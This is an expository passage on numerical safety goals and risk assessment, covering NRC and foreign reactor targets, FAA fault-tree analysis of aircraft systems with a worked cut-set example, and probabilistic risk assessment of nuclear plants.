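The American goals have no upper limit above which a plant's risk is unacceptable. The ACRS included both a limit and a goal in its 1980 trial set, and it kept returning to the idea. In April 2000 a majority of its members urged the Commission to declare plants unacceptable above a core damage frequency of about one in 1,000 or a large early release frequency of about one in 10,000. Between the limit and the goal, the NRC would weigh the cost of improvements against their benefit. Three members dissented,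 and Commissioner Edward McGaffigan agreed with them that the plan was premature and would take people away from more useful work.

Britain's nuclear regulator uses pairs of numbers. The yearly risk that an accident at a site kills a given person outside it should be no more than one in 10,000, and if it is below one in a million, inspectors need not press the plant to reduce it further. The lower number is twice the American figure for prompt death, and the upper one is 200 times that figure. However, the British numbers also cover deaths from cancer, and the American figure is an average over everyone within a mile.

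Other regulators also set numerical targets for radioactive releases. Finland's regulator required new designs to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 100,000 a year, and that of releases of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 below 5 in 10 million a year. Caesium-137 is the main substance that makes land uninhabitable for decades, and Fukushima released roughly a hundred times the Finnish threshold. In 2013 Japan's regulator adopted the same threshold, with the aim, rather than the requirement, that larger releases occur no more than about once in a million reactor-years.

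### Crowds, land and lost homes

The health objectives are set in terms of the risk to an average person, regardless of how many people live near the plant. Suppose two plants are both exactly at the cancer objective, one with 1,000 people within ten miles and the other with a million. The first would be expected to cause one death every 500 years and the second two deaths every year, yet both would meet the objective. Callan pointed out that the NRC adds up the harm to everyone within 50 miles when it weighs the costs and benefits of a new requirement. It doesn't do this when it compares a plant with the safety goals, even though the second goal is about risk to society.

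The objectives also don't cover land contamination. The ACRS discussed the loss of farmland or a major aquifer in 1980, but proposed no goal because it had not found a sound basis for a number. In 1998 Callan's staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination could be one of the main costs of an accident to society, but wanted further study before recommending anything. Two years later the staff advised against a goal because the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. They suggested adding a sentence saying there should be "no adverse impact on the environment", and all five commissioners rejected it. Diaz called it potentially unbounded, and Meserve noted that nobody can always eliminate adverse impacts.

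The Fukushima accident of 2011 strengthened the objection. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them elderly evacuees. Critics of the traditional goals argue that a standard based on radiation deaths leaves out most of the harm.

Moving people away improves a plant's score. Travers explained that in a severe accident with large releases, much of the population's dose comes from contaminated ground and food rather than from inhaling the passing cloud. The dose therefore depends heavily on how much land the authorities close. The NRC's calculations assumed that people would move out if they faced more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter threshold would lower the calculated number of cancers but raise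 the number of people who lose their homes. A large release also doesn't count as a large early release if it begins after the neighbours have left.

The NRC's cost-benefit guidelines do consider contaminated land, and any limit on core damage also reduces contamination. But the guidelines apply when the agency is considering a new requirement, and they set no limit on contamination. In 2000, the weakness of the available tools was a fair reason not to predict how many square miles an accident would contaminate. It is a poor reason to have no number at all, since the Finnish and Japanese figures cover only what leaves the plant and don't require predicting where the wind will carry it.

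### A risk target of the applicant's choosing

The complaint about unexplained figures concerned Part 53, a new set of licensing requirements meant to suit any reactor design. The NRC proposed it in October 2024, received 915 separate comments, and published its replies in March 2026. An applicant must propose a "comprehensive risk metric", which measures the plant's overall risk, and a value the plant should meet. The NRC then decides whether to approve them. The health objectives are one acceptable choice, but the rule does not require them.

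One reason for the flexibility is that some of the new designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt, and the NRC noted that it may not be possible to define "core damage" in a useful way for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Another is that staff drafts had included the health objectives as requirements, and in March 2024 the Commission told the staff to take them out.

One commenter, Hybrid Power Technologies, wanted the whole section deleted and called the metric a "back-door" way of bringing the health objectives in again. Another wanted the objectives written into the rule because human health should rank above efficiency. A third thought the requirement was too subjective to guarantee that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. The NRC gave all three much the same answer, that applicants may use the objectives or propose something else.

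Several commenters asked what the metric was for. One argued that if it covers total risk, and the NRC accepts the value as an "appropriate level of safety", it makes no sense to say that a plant meeting it might still lack adequate protection. The NRC replied that the two phrases have different meanings. Adequate protection is the legal minimum, and the agency judges it from all of its requirements together, including the metric, because "no single regulatory requirement" governs whether a plant is "safe enough".

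In 1990 the Commission had told its staff that the safety goals do define "how safe is safe enough". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the 1990 one was about how far to go in proposing improvements, and the Commission said at the time that the goals were not for deciding individual licences. Still, the agency used to have one published answer to that question and now lets each applicant suggest its own.

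This makes comparison between plants difficult. The NRC told one commenter that Part 53 is not meant to establish safety by comparing reactors, and told another that the rule would ensure a level of safety comparable to the existing fleet. Both statements could be true, but if one company uses the health objectives and another uses a limit on the dose from its worst credible accident, the approved figures won't show which plant is safer.

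Another commenter objected to the name "risk performance objective", because people measure performance and calculate risk. The NRC answered that its usage since 1999 had covered calculated outcomes as well as measured ones. The commenter still had a point, because a company can use a model to meet the objective before the reactor has ever run. In response to comments, the NRC also changed the rule to let applicants use other systematic risk evaluations in place of a full probabilistic risk assessment.

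Some commenters predicted that applicants would use the 1986 objectives anyway, because the NRC had needed many years and several layers of approval to develop its own measures, and no company could repeat that within one licence application. The NRC disagreed and said it would publish a guide on how to propose alternatives. The commenters are probably right about the first few applicants, because a company that wants a licence quickly has little reason to argue for a new measure of risk when the agency has already said it will accept the old one.

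## Fault-tree analysis of an aircraft system

An applicant for a Part 53 licence may propose its own measure of risk and its own target. For large aircraft, the FAA sets the numerical target, and the manufacturer must show that its design meets it, mainly by fault-tree analysis. Engineers start with one unwanted event, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then estimate how likely each combination is and add up the probabilities.

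### Choosing what to analyse

The work starts early in a project, with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems must do, consider what would happen if each function stopped working or worked wrongly, and assign a severity class to each outcome. The resulting list of failures is much shorter than a list of parts. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but its failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of prediction.

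Severity also depends on the phase of flight, the weather, and whether the crew would notice the problem in time to respond. Two failures that are minor on their own may be hazardous together. Warnings need their own entries. If a failure would be catastrophic when the pilots don't know about it, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be extremely improbable. The FAA also expects manufacturers to class the loss of such a warning as at least a major condition, unless they can show otherwise.

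The rest of the analysis depends on this list of failure conditions. A condition that nobody thought of gets no fault tree and no probability, and no calculation will reveal that it is missing. The FAA says that making the list complete takes experienced engineering judgment.

Each hazardous or catastrophic condition on the list normally needs a detailed analysis. In a fault tree, the condition becomes the "top event", which for aircraft is usually something that happens within a single flight, according to PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a help page for reliability software. But for very simple and conventional installations, the FAA may accept experienced judgment without any calculation, even when the condition is catastrophic.

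### Gates and minimal cut sets

Below the top event, the tree branches through logical gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events beneath it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The branches end in basic events, such as a valve sticking, for which engineers can find a failure rate.

Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and loses pressure only if both stop. Each pump stops if it breaks, or if the electrical supply that feeds both of them fails. Writing A and B for the two pumps breaking and S for the loss of the supply, the tree is

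(A or S) and (B or S)

which is logically the same as

S or (A and B)

The second version is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The two here are S alone and A together with B. A and S together would also cause a loss of pressure, but that set isn't minimal because S is enough without A.

This reduction changes the calculated probability. If each pump fails on one flight in 1,000 and the supply fails on one in 100,000, the correct figure is about eleven in a million. Multiplying the probabilities of the original tree's two branches, as if they were independent, gives about one in a million. The cut sets are also useful before anyone assigns probabilities to them. S alone causes the loss of hydraulic pressure, so if that loss is catastrophic, the ban on single failures rules out this design, however reliable the supply is.

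To find the basic events, engineers also work from the parts up. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. The FAA warns that these lists typically cover only the dominant failure modes and may miss others, such as an intermittent short circuit that keeps a monitor from detecting a fault. It therefore suggests using the fault tree to find places where an obscure failure could defeat the design.

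For modern microchips, the FAA accepts that a complete part-by-part analysis isn't feasible. Manufacturers can instead analyse a unit by its functions and compensate for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of the unit causes the failure condition. Where failures and repairs interact in ways that are hard to show in a fault tree, they can use a Markov model, which tracks the probability that the system is in each of its possible states. These models quickly become unwieldy as the number of states grows.

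### Failure rates and exposure times

Each basic event needs a failure rate. The FAA prefers rates based on the service history of the same or similar components in the same or similar conditions, and it expects them to cover all causes of failure. When a new kind of system has no adequate history, the manufacturer can build extra caution into the analysis and then collect data in service. If the data are good, the manufacturer may be able to lengthen the intervals between checks.

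Some trees include outside events, such as a strong crosswind. The FAA publishes probabilities for these that manufacturers may use without further justification, but some are hard to reconcile. For example, it lists the probability that an aircraft gets into a condition requiring a stall warning during a flight as both one in 100, from in-service observation, and four in a million, from a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The first figure is 2,500 times the second.

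Suppose that such a condition would be catastrophic without a warning, and that flights last an hour. Based on the numbers alone, an analyst could allow the warning system to fail on at most one flight in 10 million using the higher figure, or one in 4,000 using the lower.

The failure rate then has to be multiplied by the exposure time. PTC describes how this depends on the way the aircraft uses the part:

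- If the part works at the start of the flight and the aircraft uses it throughout, the exposure time is the length of the flight.
- If the aircraft uses it only in certain phases, and something checks it at the start of the flight or just before use, the exposure time is shorter than the flight.
- If nobody knows at the start of the flight whether it works, the exposure time is the interval between checks, which may cover hundreds of flights.
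- If a monitor watches it, the exposure time depends on how much the monitor can detect and how often something checks the monitor.

A monitor that misses a few failures is much less useful than a perfect one. The first section described a component that fails four times in a million hours and has a 0.004 chance of failing between checks 1,000 hours apart. Suppose that a monitor checks the component before every 2.5-hour flight but can detect only 95 percent of its failures. The probability that the component has failed is then about 0.0002, and nearly all of this comes from the 5 percent of failures that the monitor can't detect. This probability is 19 times lower than it would be without a monitor, but a perfect monitor would make it 400 times lower.

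### Seven cut sets and a 2.5-hour flight

The FAA's circular includes a worked example with ten basic events and seven minimal cut sets, for an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. Events are labelled L if they are latent failures, which can stay hidden from one flight to the next, and A if they are active failures, which can't. If the failures in a cut set are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities.

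For example, A001 fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing on a 2.5-hour flight is 0.25 in a million. L001, the component from the first section, has a 4,000 in a million chance of having failed by the end of its 1,000-hour check interval. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a billion.

| Cut set | Active failures, chance per million flights | Latent failures, chance per million of being present | Combined chance per billion flights | Extra tests for latent failures |
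|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001: 0.25 | L001: 4,000 | 1.000 | fails on latency |
| 2 | A002: 50 | L003: 10 | 0.500 | fails on residual risk |
| 3 | A004: 25 | L003: 10 | 0.250 | fails on residual risk |
| 4 | A004: 25 | L005: 10 | 0.250 | passes |
| 5 | A002: 50; A005: 2.5 | none | 0.125 | not applicable |
| 6 | A003: 1.625 | L004: 1 | 0.002 | passes |
| 7 | A002: 50 | L001: 4,000; L002: 500 | 0.100 | not applicable |
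| Total | | | 2.227 | |

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets slightly overstates the total, because two of them could occur on the same flight, but the overlap is negligible at probabilities this small. The total is about 2.2 in a billion per flight. Dividing by the flight's 2.5 hours gives 0.89 in a billion per flight hour, just under the limit.

The total is pessimistic because the FAA's example uses the chance that a latent part has failed by the end of its check interval, when that chance is highest. The chance is close to zero just after a check. Averaged over all the flights between checks, the total would be about 0.5 in a billion per flight hour.

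Dividing by flight length is more controversial when the danger is concentrated in one phase of flight. MathPages considers a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour, with a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe on each flight. If flights last ten hours, this comes to one in a billion per hour, which just meets the limit. If they last two hours, it comes to five in a billion, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of flight hours. The FAA's rule for such conditions is to divide by one hour, which gives ten in a billion for both aircraft, so both fail.

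MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA's rule defeats the purpose of the division, which is to compare aircraft by deaths per passenger-mile. This is correct if that is the purpose. But a passenger takes off once whether the flight is long or short, and the FAA doesn't want the risk of a dangerous half hour to be "averaged out" over the hours that follow. Regulators could reasonably choose either approach, but Europe's differs from the FAA's, and a manufacturer that sells in both markets has to deal with the difference.

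### Two tests for hidden failures

Cut sets 1, 2 and 3 fail further tests, even though the total is within the limit. These tests cover catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has happened, the aircraft is one failure away from catastrophe without anyone knowing.

In the residual-risk test, analysts assume that the latent failure has already happened and add up the probabilities of all the active failures that would then cause the catastrophe. The sum should be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. In the latency test, they take each active failure and add up the probabilities that the latent failures paired with it are present. Each sum should be no more than one in 1,000.

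L001 has a probability of four in 1,000, so it fails the latency test. Checking it every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would bring that probability down to the limit of one in 1,000 and reduce the total for the whole tree from 0.89 to 0.56 in a billion per hour.

L003 does not pass the residual-risk test. It pairs with both A002 and A004, whose combined failure rate of three per 100,000 hours is three times the limit. The FAA sometimes allows twice the limit, but not three times. Checking L003 every five hours instead of every ten wouldn't help, because the test assumes it has already failed. Checking it before every flight would help, because a failure could then stay hidden for only one flight. Otherwise the manufacturer would need more reliable active parts or another layer of protection.

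These tests exist because an average can hide a small number of very dangerous flights. A fleet of a thousand airliners that flies 75 million hours would make 30 million flights of this length. L003 would be in a failed state on fewer than 200 of them, but on each of those the chance of a catastrophe would be about one in 13,000, more than 30,000 times the average for this failure condition. L001 would affect about 60,000 flights, with a much lower risk on each.

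Before the 2024 rule, the FAA could certify an aircraft with this kind of weakness. Manufacturers must now eliminate, where practical, every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where elimination is impractical, they must minimize the time the failure could go undetected. They can use the two tests only after showing that it is impractical to add more protection against the pair of failures.

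The FAA had proposed writing the limit of one in 1,000 into the rule for all of these latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to happen before a catastrophe. The FAA moved the general limit into the circular, as one acceptable way to comply, and kept it as a requirement only for pairs of failures. Cut set 7 contains L001 but needs three failures, so it doesn't have to pass the two tests.

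The overall limit still applies. A pair of failures that only just passed both tests would have a probability of one in 100 million per hour, ten times too high. All of the figures depend on airlines carrying out the checks on time. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to list the necessary checks among the aircraft's mandatory limitations, which they already did as industry practice.

### Mistakes in the published method

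The FAA's table for this example contains two misprints. It gives the failure rates of L003 in cut set 2 and L005 in cut set 4 as 10⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶. The probabilities printed beside these rates are correct.

The table also mixes up its units. The residual-risk limit is a probability per flight hour, but in several places the FAA compares it with the probability for a whole 2.5-hour flight and labels that "per flight hour" too. For L003 it adds 5 and 2.5 to get 7.5 in 100,000, when the hourly figure is 3 in 100,000. L003 exceeds the limit either way, but the choice matters for cut set 4, where A004 has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 per hour and so meets the limit. An engineer who used the L003 method would get 2.5 in 100,000 and reject it.

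MathPages, whose author worked on the latest update of ARP 4761, an industry guide to safety assessment, makes a more serious criticism, arguing that nobody can follow the circular's instructions for calculating the average probability per flight hour. Under the older method, which an advisory group drafted in 2002 and Europe adopted, analysts calculate the probability that the failure condition is present on each flight, average it over all flights, and divide by the average flight length. The FAA's 2022 draft used essentially the same method. When a commenter asked for worked examples, the FAA declined to add them but rewrote the section before publishing it.

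The published text still begins with the older instruction to calculate the probability for each flight, add up these probabilities and divide by the number of flights. The formula for a part checked before each flight does this. For a part in an unknown state, the formula instead takes the probability that the part has failed by the end of "the certain flight" and divides it by the number of flights. The text does not specify which flight this is, so MathPages concludes that the formula has no definite value.

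The criticism is mostly right, but one reading does give an answer if the calculation uses the last flight before the check. The chance that L001 has failed by then is 0.004. Dividing by the 400 flights in the interval gives one in 100,000 per flight, or four in a million per hour, which is just the failure rate of the part. The older method gives an average chance of 0.002 that L001 has failed on any given flight, or 800 in a million per hour, which is 200 times higher. If the loss of L001 were a major failure condition, with a limit of ten in a million per hour, it would meet the limit by the first calculation and exceed it by a factor of 80 by the second.

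The failure rate is the wrong measure for latent failures. In an example from MathPages, a latent failure occurs seven times in the life of a fleet and lasts ten flights each time, so the fleet makes 70 flights while one failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics check for it only every 10,000 flights, that number rises to 70,000, but the failure rate stays the same. The FAA's limit of one in 1,000 applies to the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time, so its circular is inconsistent.

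MathPages is also right that the formulas are for a single element, while most of the cut sets in the FAA's example contain both active and latent failures. But it goes too far in saying that nobody can use the text to show compliance. An engineer who follows the opening instruction and ignores the faulty formula will arrive at the older method, though they have to know beforehand which part to ignore. The FAA also accepts other methods.

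### Why the method suits familiar hardware

No manufacturer could test an aircraft for a billion hours, so the calculation multiplies failure rates that are high enough to measure. In a fleet of a thousand airliners flying a total of three million hours a year, a part like L003 would fail about three times a year if each aircraft carried one. Ten years would produce about 30 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate. Even A001 and L004, the most reliable parts in the example, would each fail about once every three years.

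The method also needs the tree to be complete, and engineers have a good chance of achieving this when the hardware is familiar. A valve can fail by sticking open, sticking shut or leaking, and in few other ways. The drawings show how the parts connect. Similar systems have often flown for decades on other aircraft, so someone has probably already encountered any unexpected way the design can fail. None of this gives a rate for design mistakes, including software errors, so the tree has no numbers for them.

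Even for hardware, the FAA does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient evidence. It tells manufacturers to justify their assumptions, data and techniques. Where they can't validate something that matters to the result, they should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would hold if the uncertain inputs changed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had recommended that the FAA train its engineers to look for this in designs that use new technology.

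The total in the FAA's worked example is sensitive to errors in the failure rates. A factor of two is not a large error for a rate borrowed from similar parts on another aircraft. If every rate were twice as high, each pair of failures would be four times as likely and the set of three would be eight times as likely. The total would rise from 0.89 to 3.7 in a billion per hour, which is above the limit even with the factor of three that the FAA may allow. If latent failures were averaged over their check intervals, the total with doubled rates would be about 2.1 in a billion per hour, which the FAA might accept.

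## Probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor

Reactor engineers try to add up the probabilities of all the ways a plant can fail, a sum that British aviation regulators found impractical for the failure conditions on an aircraft. This is called a probabilistic risk assessment, and they use it to estimate how often a plant will have serious accidents and how much harm those accidents will do. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* lists the questions the analysts have to answer: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and how confident they are in the other answers.

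To assess a whole plant, analysts have to work forwards from causes as well as backwards from failures with fault trees. They start with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and draw an event tree. The tree branches each time the plant needs a safety function, depending on whether that function works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either safely cooled fuel or a damaged core.

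### From a power cut to a damaged core

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real plant. Suppose that a reactor loses its outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs a steady supply of water. Two diesel generators should start and power the pumps, but there is a 0.001 chance that both fail. A separate pump runs on the plant's own steam, and it has a 0.05 chance of failing. If it does, there is a 0.3 chance that nobody restores power in time. The frequency of this sequence is

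0.03 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.00000045

or about 4.5 in 10 million per year.

The first of these numbers is a frequency, and the others are probabilities that depend on everything earlier in the sequence. If a hurricane caused the power cut, for example, repairs would probably take longer than after a fault at a substation, and 0.3 could be much too low.

The tree must also include cases in which the steam-driven pump works at first but stops when the batteries that power its controls run out. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, modelled a large earthquake at a real American plant and assumed that the batteries would keep the pump running for four hours. In the model, core damage began after 16 hours, compared with about four hours without the pump's help.

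If the extra time cuts the chance that power is still off from 0.3 to 0.05, the sequence in which the pump works but power returns too late has a frequency of 1.4 in a million per year. That is three times the frequency of the sequence in which the pump fails, because the pump works 19 times out of 20.

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Outside power | Outcome | Frequency per million years |
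|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one works | not needed | not needed | fuel cooled | 29,970 |
| both fail | works | back in time | fuel cooled | 27.1 |
| both fail | works | not back in time | core damage | 1.4 |
| both fail | fails | back in time | fuel cooled | 1.1 |
| both fail | fails | not back in time | core damage | 0.45 |

Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. The top event of one tree would be the failure of both diesel generators, and its minimal cut sets would include a blocked fuel line on one generator while mechanics are repairing the other. If each generator failed one time in 50, both would fail independently with probability 0.0004, so more than half of the 0.001 would have to come from single causes that disable both.

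Analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can identify. They add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, often hundreds of them, to get the plant's core damage frequency. About 220 sequences, each with a frequency of 4.5 in 10 million, would add up to the NRC's goal of one in 10,000. The trees can overlap, so analysts have to avoid counting the same accident twice. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* points out, a loss of outside power also stops the normal flow of water to the reactor, and the loss of that flow is itself an initiating event.

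The analysis up to this point is a Level 1 assessment, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. Level 2 covers the containment and the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 covers the resulting illness and land contamination.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, where reactors made plutonium for American weapons, proposed estimating the probability of a reactor disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts that within eight months the company realised it could not get realistic answers. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

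In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published an alarming estimate of the harm a worst-case accident could do, but had no method for calculating how likely such an accident was. The nuclear industry began using fault trees in the 1960s, after engineers had used them in the Minuteman missile programme. NASA also tried them but backed away because the results were so uncertain, which gave opponents of nuclear power an argument against relying on the technique.

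The Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. Rasmussen's team assessed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years. They also concluded that small leaks, equipment failures and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the regulators' main concern.

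The NRC then asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainties. The panel could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, so nobody could defend the figure of one in 20,000 even as a cautious upper estimate. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

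Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as a greater danger than a large pipe break. The accident supported that ranking, but a single event was poor evidence of how often such accidents happen.

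The NRC's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five plants and included uncertainty in the calculation. In such studies, analysts give each uncertain input a range of possible values, with a probability for each value, instead of a single number. A computer picks one value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats the process thousands of times. Analysts usually report the mean of the resulting distribution and a range that contains 90 percent of the results. In the 1990 study, panels of experts supplied many of the ranges where data were lacking.

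For accidents that began with failures inside the plant, the calculated core damage frequencies of the five plants differed by more than a factor of ten, so an average for American reactors would reveal little about any one reactor. Two groups reviewed the second draft, one for the NRC and one for the American Nuclear Society, and both recommended publishing it without major reanalysis.

### One plant in detail

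In 2011 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to carry out the first study through all three levels since 1990. The owner of a plant with two reactors volunteered its data, and the staff modelled the plant as it was in 2012. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023) gives draft results for one reactor while it is running. It also gives results recalculated with equipment the plant has since added, mainly better seals for the main coolant pumps, and portable pumps and generators that the industry adopted after Fukushima.

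| Cause of accident | Plant in 2012, core damage per million years of operation | With later equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and floods inside the plant | 65 | 27 |
| Fires inside the plant | 61 | 53 |
| Earthquakes | 11 | 8.5 |
| High winds | 14 | 4.8 |
| Total | 150 | 93 |

The 2012 total is 1.5 times the NRC's goal, and the later one is just under it.

Operator mistakes contribute more to the fire risk than any other kind of failure. In 24 percent of that risk, operators fail to start an emergency cooling method that lets hot water out of the reactor and pumps cold water in. In 11 percent, they fail to switch off the main coolant pumps within 13 minutes of the seals losing their cooling, which can start a leak.

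Analysts estimate the probability of such mistakes from how much time the operators have, how clear the procedures are, and whether an earlier mistake makes the next one more likely. These estimates are hard to check because operators rarely face these situations, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to make them for flight crews. If the chance of failing to start the emergency cooling were twice the assumed value, the 2012 fire risk would rise from 61 to about 76 in a million. But leaving out human error would be worse, because the estimate would then omit much of the fire risk.

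For earthquakes, analysts divide the possible shaking into bands of strength, estimate how often each band occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that shaking of that strength leads to core damage. The strongest earthquakes in the study would almost certainly damage the core, but they are so rare that they contribute only 2 percent of the earthquake risk. About three-quarters of the risk comes from shaking between 0.5 and 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity.

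Straight-line winds cause about 75 percent of the wind risk, and more than three-quarters of that comes from speeds below 129 miles an hour. Five accident sequences in which wind cuts the outside power and the diesel generators fail at the same time for unrelated reasons account for about 63 percent of the wind risk, so engineers know where to look for improvements.

A reactor still has some risk when it is shut down, because the fuel needs cooling and mechanics take some of the backup equipment out of service for maintenance. The operators may also lower the water level before refuelling, which leaves them little time to respond if cooling stops. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, calculated a core damage frequency of 13 in a million per year for the same plant during shutdowns, or about half that with the later equipment. The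 NRC did not calculate the risk from fires, earthquakes and winds during shutdowns, so these figures leave it out.

The figures so far are for one reactor, but an earthquake can damage both reactors and the pools that store their spent fuel. The same operators, portable pumps and water supplies might then have to serve the reactors and the pools. Cooper and colleagues found that earthquakes account for more than half of the frequency of accidents that damage both cores while the reactors are running. The staff worked through only one accident involving both the reactors and the pools, as a proof of concept, so the study does not provide a complete total for the site.

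### From the core to the neighbours

In the Level 2 results, about one core damage accident in a hundred leads to a large early release. Containment fails later in roughly 60 to 90 percent of accidents, depending on the cause. Sancaktar and colleagues obtained these percentages by following each accident for seven days and generally giving no credit for repairs after the molten fuel had broken through the reactor vessel. When they followed the accidents for only about two days, large releases fell to between 18 and 34 percent of core damage accidents. The outcome of a real accident would depend on what emergency crews could do in the meantime, so neither set of figures is a prediction.

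Level 3 adds the weather and the population. Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014), in *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, modelled accidents at five American sites, using the weather on 24 dates in 2011 and 2012. They estimated how many people would have to leave home for at least a year. For one type of accident at a lakeside plant in the Midwest, the estimate ranged from 200 to 100,000 depending on the weather, after they excluded the most extreme 5 percent of results at each end. The same type of accident at a plant on the eastern seashore would displace between 300,000 and a million people.

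Sancaktar and colleagues estimate the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles of the 2012 plant at 6.5 in 100 million per year, about 30 times below the NRC's objective. The calculated risk of prompt death for people living close to the plant is below one in a trillion, mainly because the model assumes they evacuate before the radioactive material reaches them.

The second figure is too uncertain to take literally, but the conclusion that the plant meets the objective is much more certain. If the analysts overlooked a type of accident that happens once in 100 million years and kills one in 20 of the people within a mile, it would add 5 in 10 billion to the yearly risk, nearly 700 times the calculated figure. The new total would still be about 1,000 times below the objective.

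### How far to trust the total

Sancaktar and colleagues found that, for the reactor in operation, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency was about 4 to 14 times the 5th percentile, depending on the cause of the accident. They considered this spread narrow and suspected that the large number of inputs was hiding the most uncertain ones. If one input is too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel, and with thousands of inputs the total can look quite certain. But an error in the structure of the model, such as a missing accident sequence, doesn't cancel this way, and drawing different values for the existing inputs won't reveal it.

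The staff therefore also tested individual assumptions. They had no detailed analysis of how often crews would fail to connect the portable equipment in time, so they relied on expert judgment. For power failures on an ordinary day, they assumed a 9 percent chance that both the portable equipment and continued use of the steam-driven pump would fail. They used 25 percent for high winds and 50 percent for fires and earthquakes.

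The assumptions matter most when a total is close to a limit. If the later equipment gave no benefit in fires, the total would be 101 in a million instead of 93, and the plant would miss the goal of one in 10,000, or 100 in a million. If the portable equipment and the pump always worked, the fire risk would still be about 50 in a million, nearly twice the 27 for failures inside the plant. Fires therefore rank first under either assumption, but the plant meets the goal under only one of them.

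Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute estimates because the same error often affects both sides. In the illustrative event tree, if outside power failed twice as often as assumed, the calculated core damage frequency would double, but adding a third diesel generator that failed independently one time in 20 would still reduce that frequency by 95 percent.

A ranking can still be wrong if analysts are more pessimistic about some hazards than others. In the earthquake model, the staff used the same 50 percent figure for nearly all strengths of shaking, which overstated the usefulness of the portable equipment in strong earthquakes and understated it in weak ones. Adding up overlapping sequences also distorts the results, because this shortcut works when probabilities are small but not when an earthquake makes most failures likely. The calculated frequency of releases following earthquakes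 was 15 in a million per year, even though the frequency of the core damage accidents that cause them was only 11 in a million.

### Using the estimates in decisions

Since 1995, the NRC's policy has been to use probabilistic risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, in ways that complement defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. The NRC told its staff to make the assessments as realistic as practicable and to use them to reduce needlessly strict requirements. Existing rules apply until the agency changes them, so a plant owner can't drop a required backup system just because its calculated safety benefit is small.

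NRC staff have used the estimates to prioritise safety issues and to help write rules, including one on reactors that fail to shut down when they should. The staff also use the estimates to grade equipment problems and near misses at individual plants by colour, from green up to red. The NRC ruled out using the results of its newest full study as the sole basis for any decision about the plant.

Plant owners also use the assessments to justify changes, such as testing a pump less often. The regulator can then look mainly at how much the change alters the core damage frequency. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveys practice across more than twenty national organisations. South Korea rejects changes that would add more than one in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly core damage frequency. It allows those that add less than one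 in a million if the existing frequency is below one in 10,000, and looks more closely at anything in between. Hungary allows no plant change that increases risk.

These rules use the assessments to compare risk before and after a change, which is what they do best, because many errors in the model affect both figures equally. But the comparison doesn't help if the model leaves out the thing that the change affects. Before calculating anything for earthquakes or winds, the NRC's analysts screened out other hazards that they judged unimportant. Some screening is unavoidable, but it depends on judging each hazard correctly, and at Fukushima the owner had underestimated the flood that disabled the plant.

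## Failures that share a cause and assumptions that prove wrong

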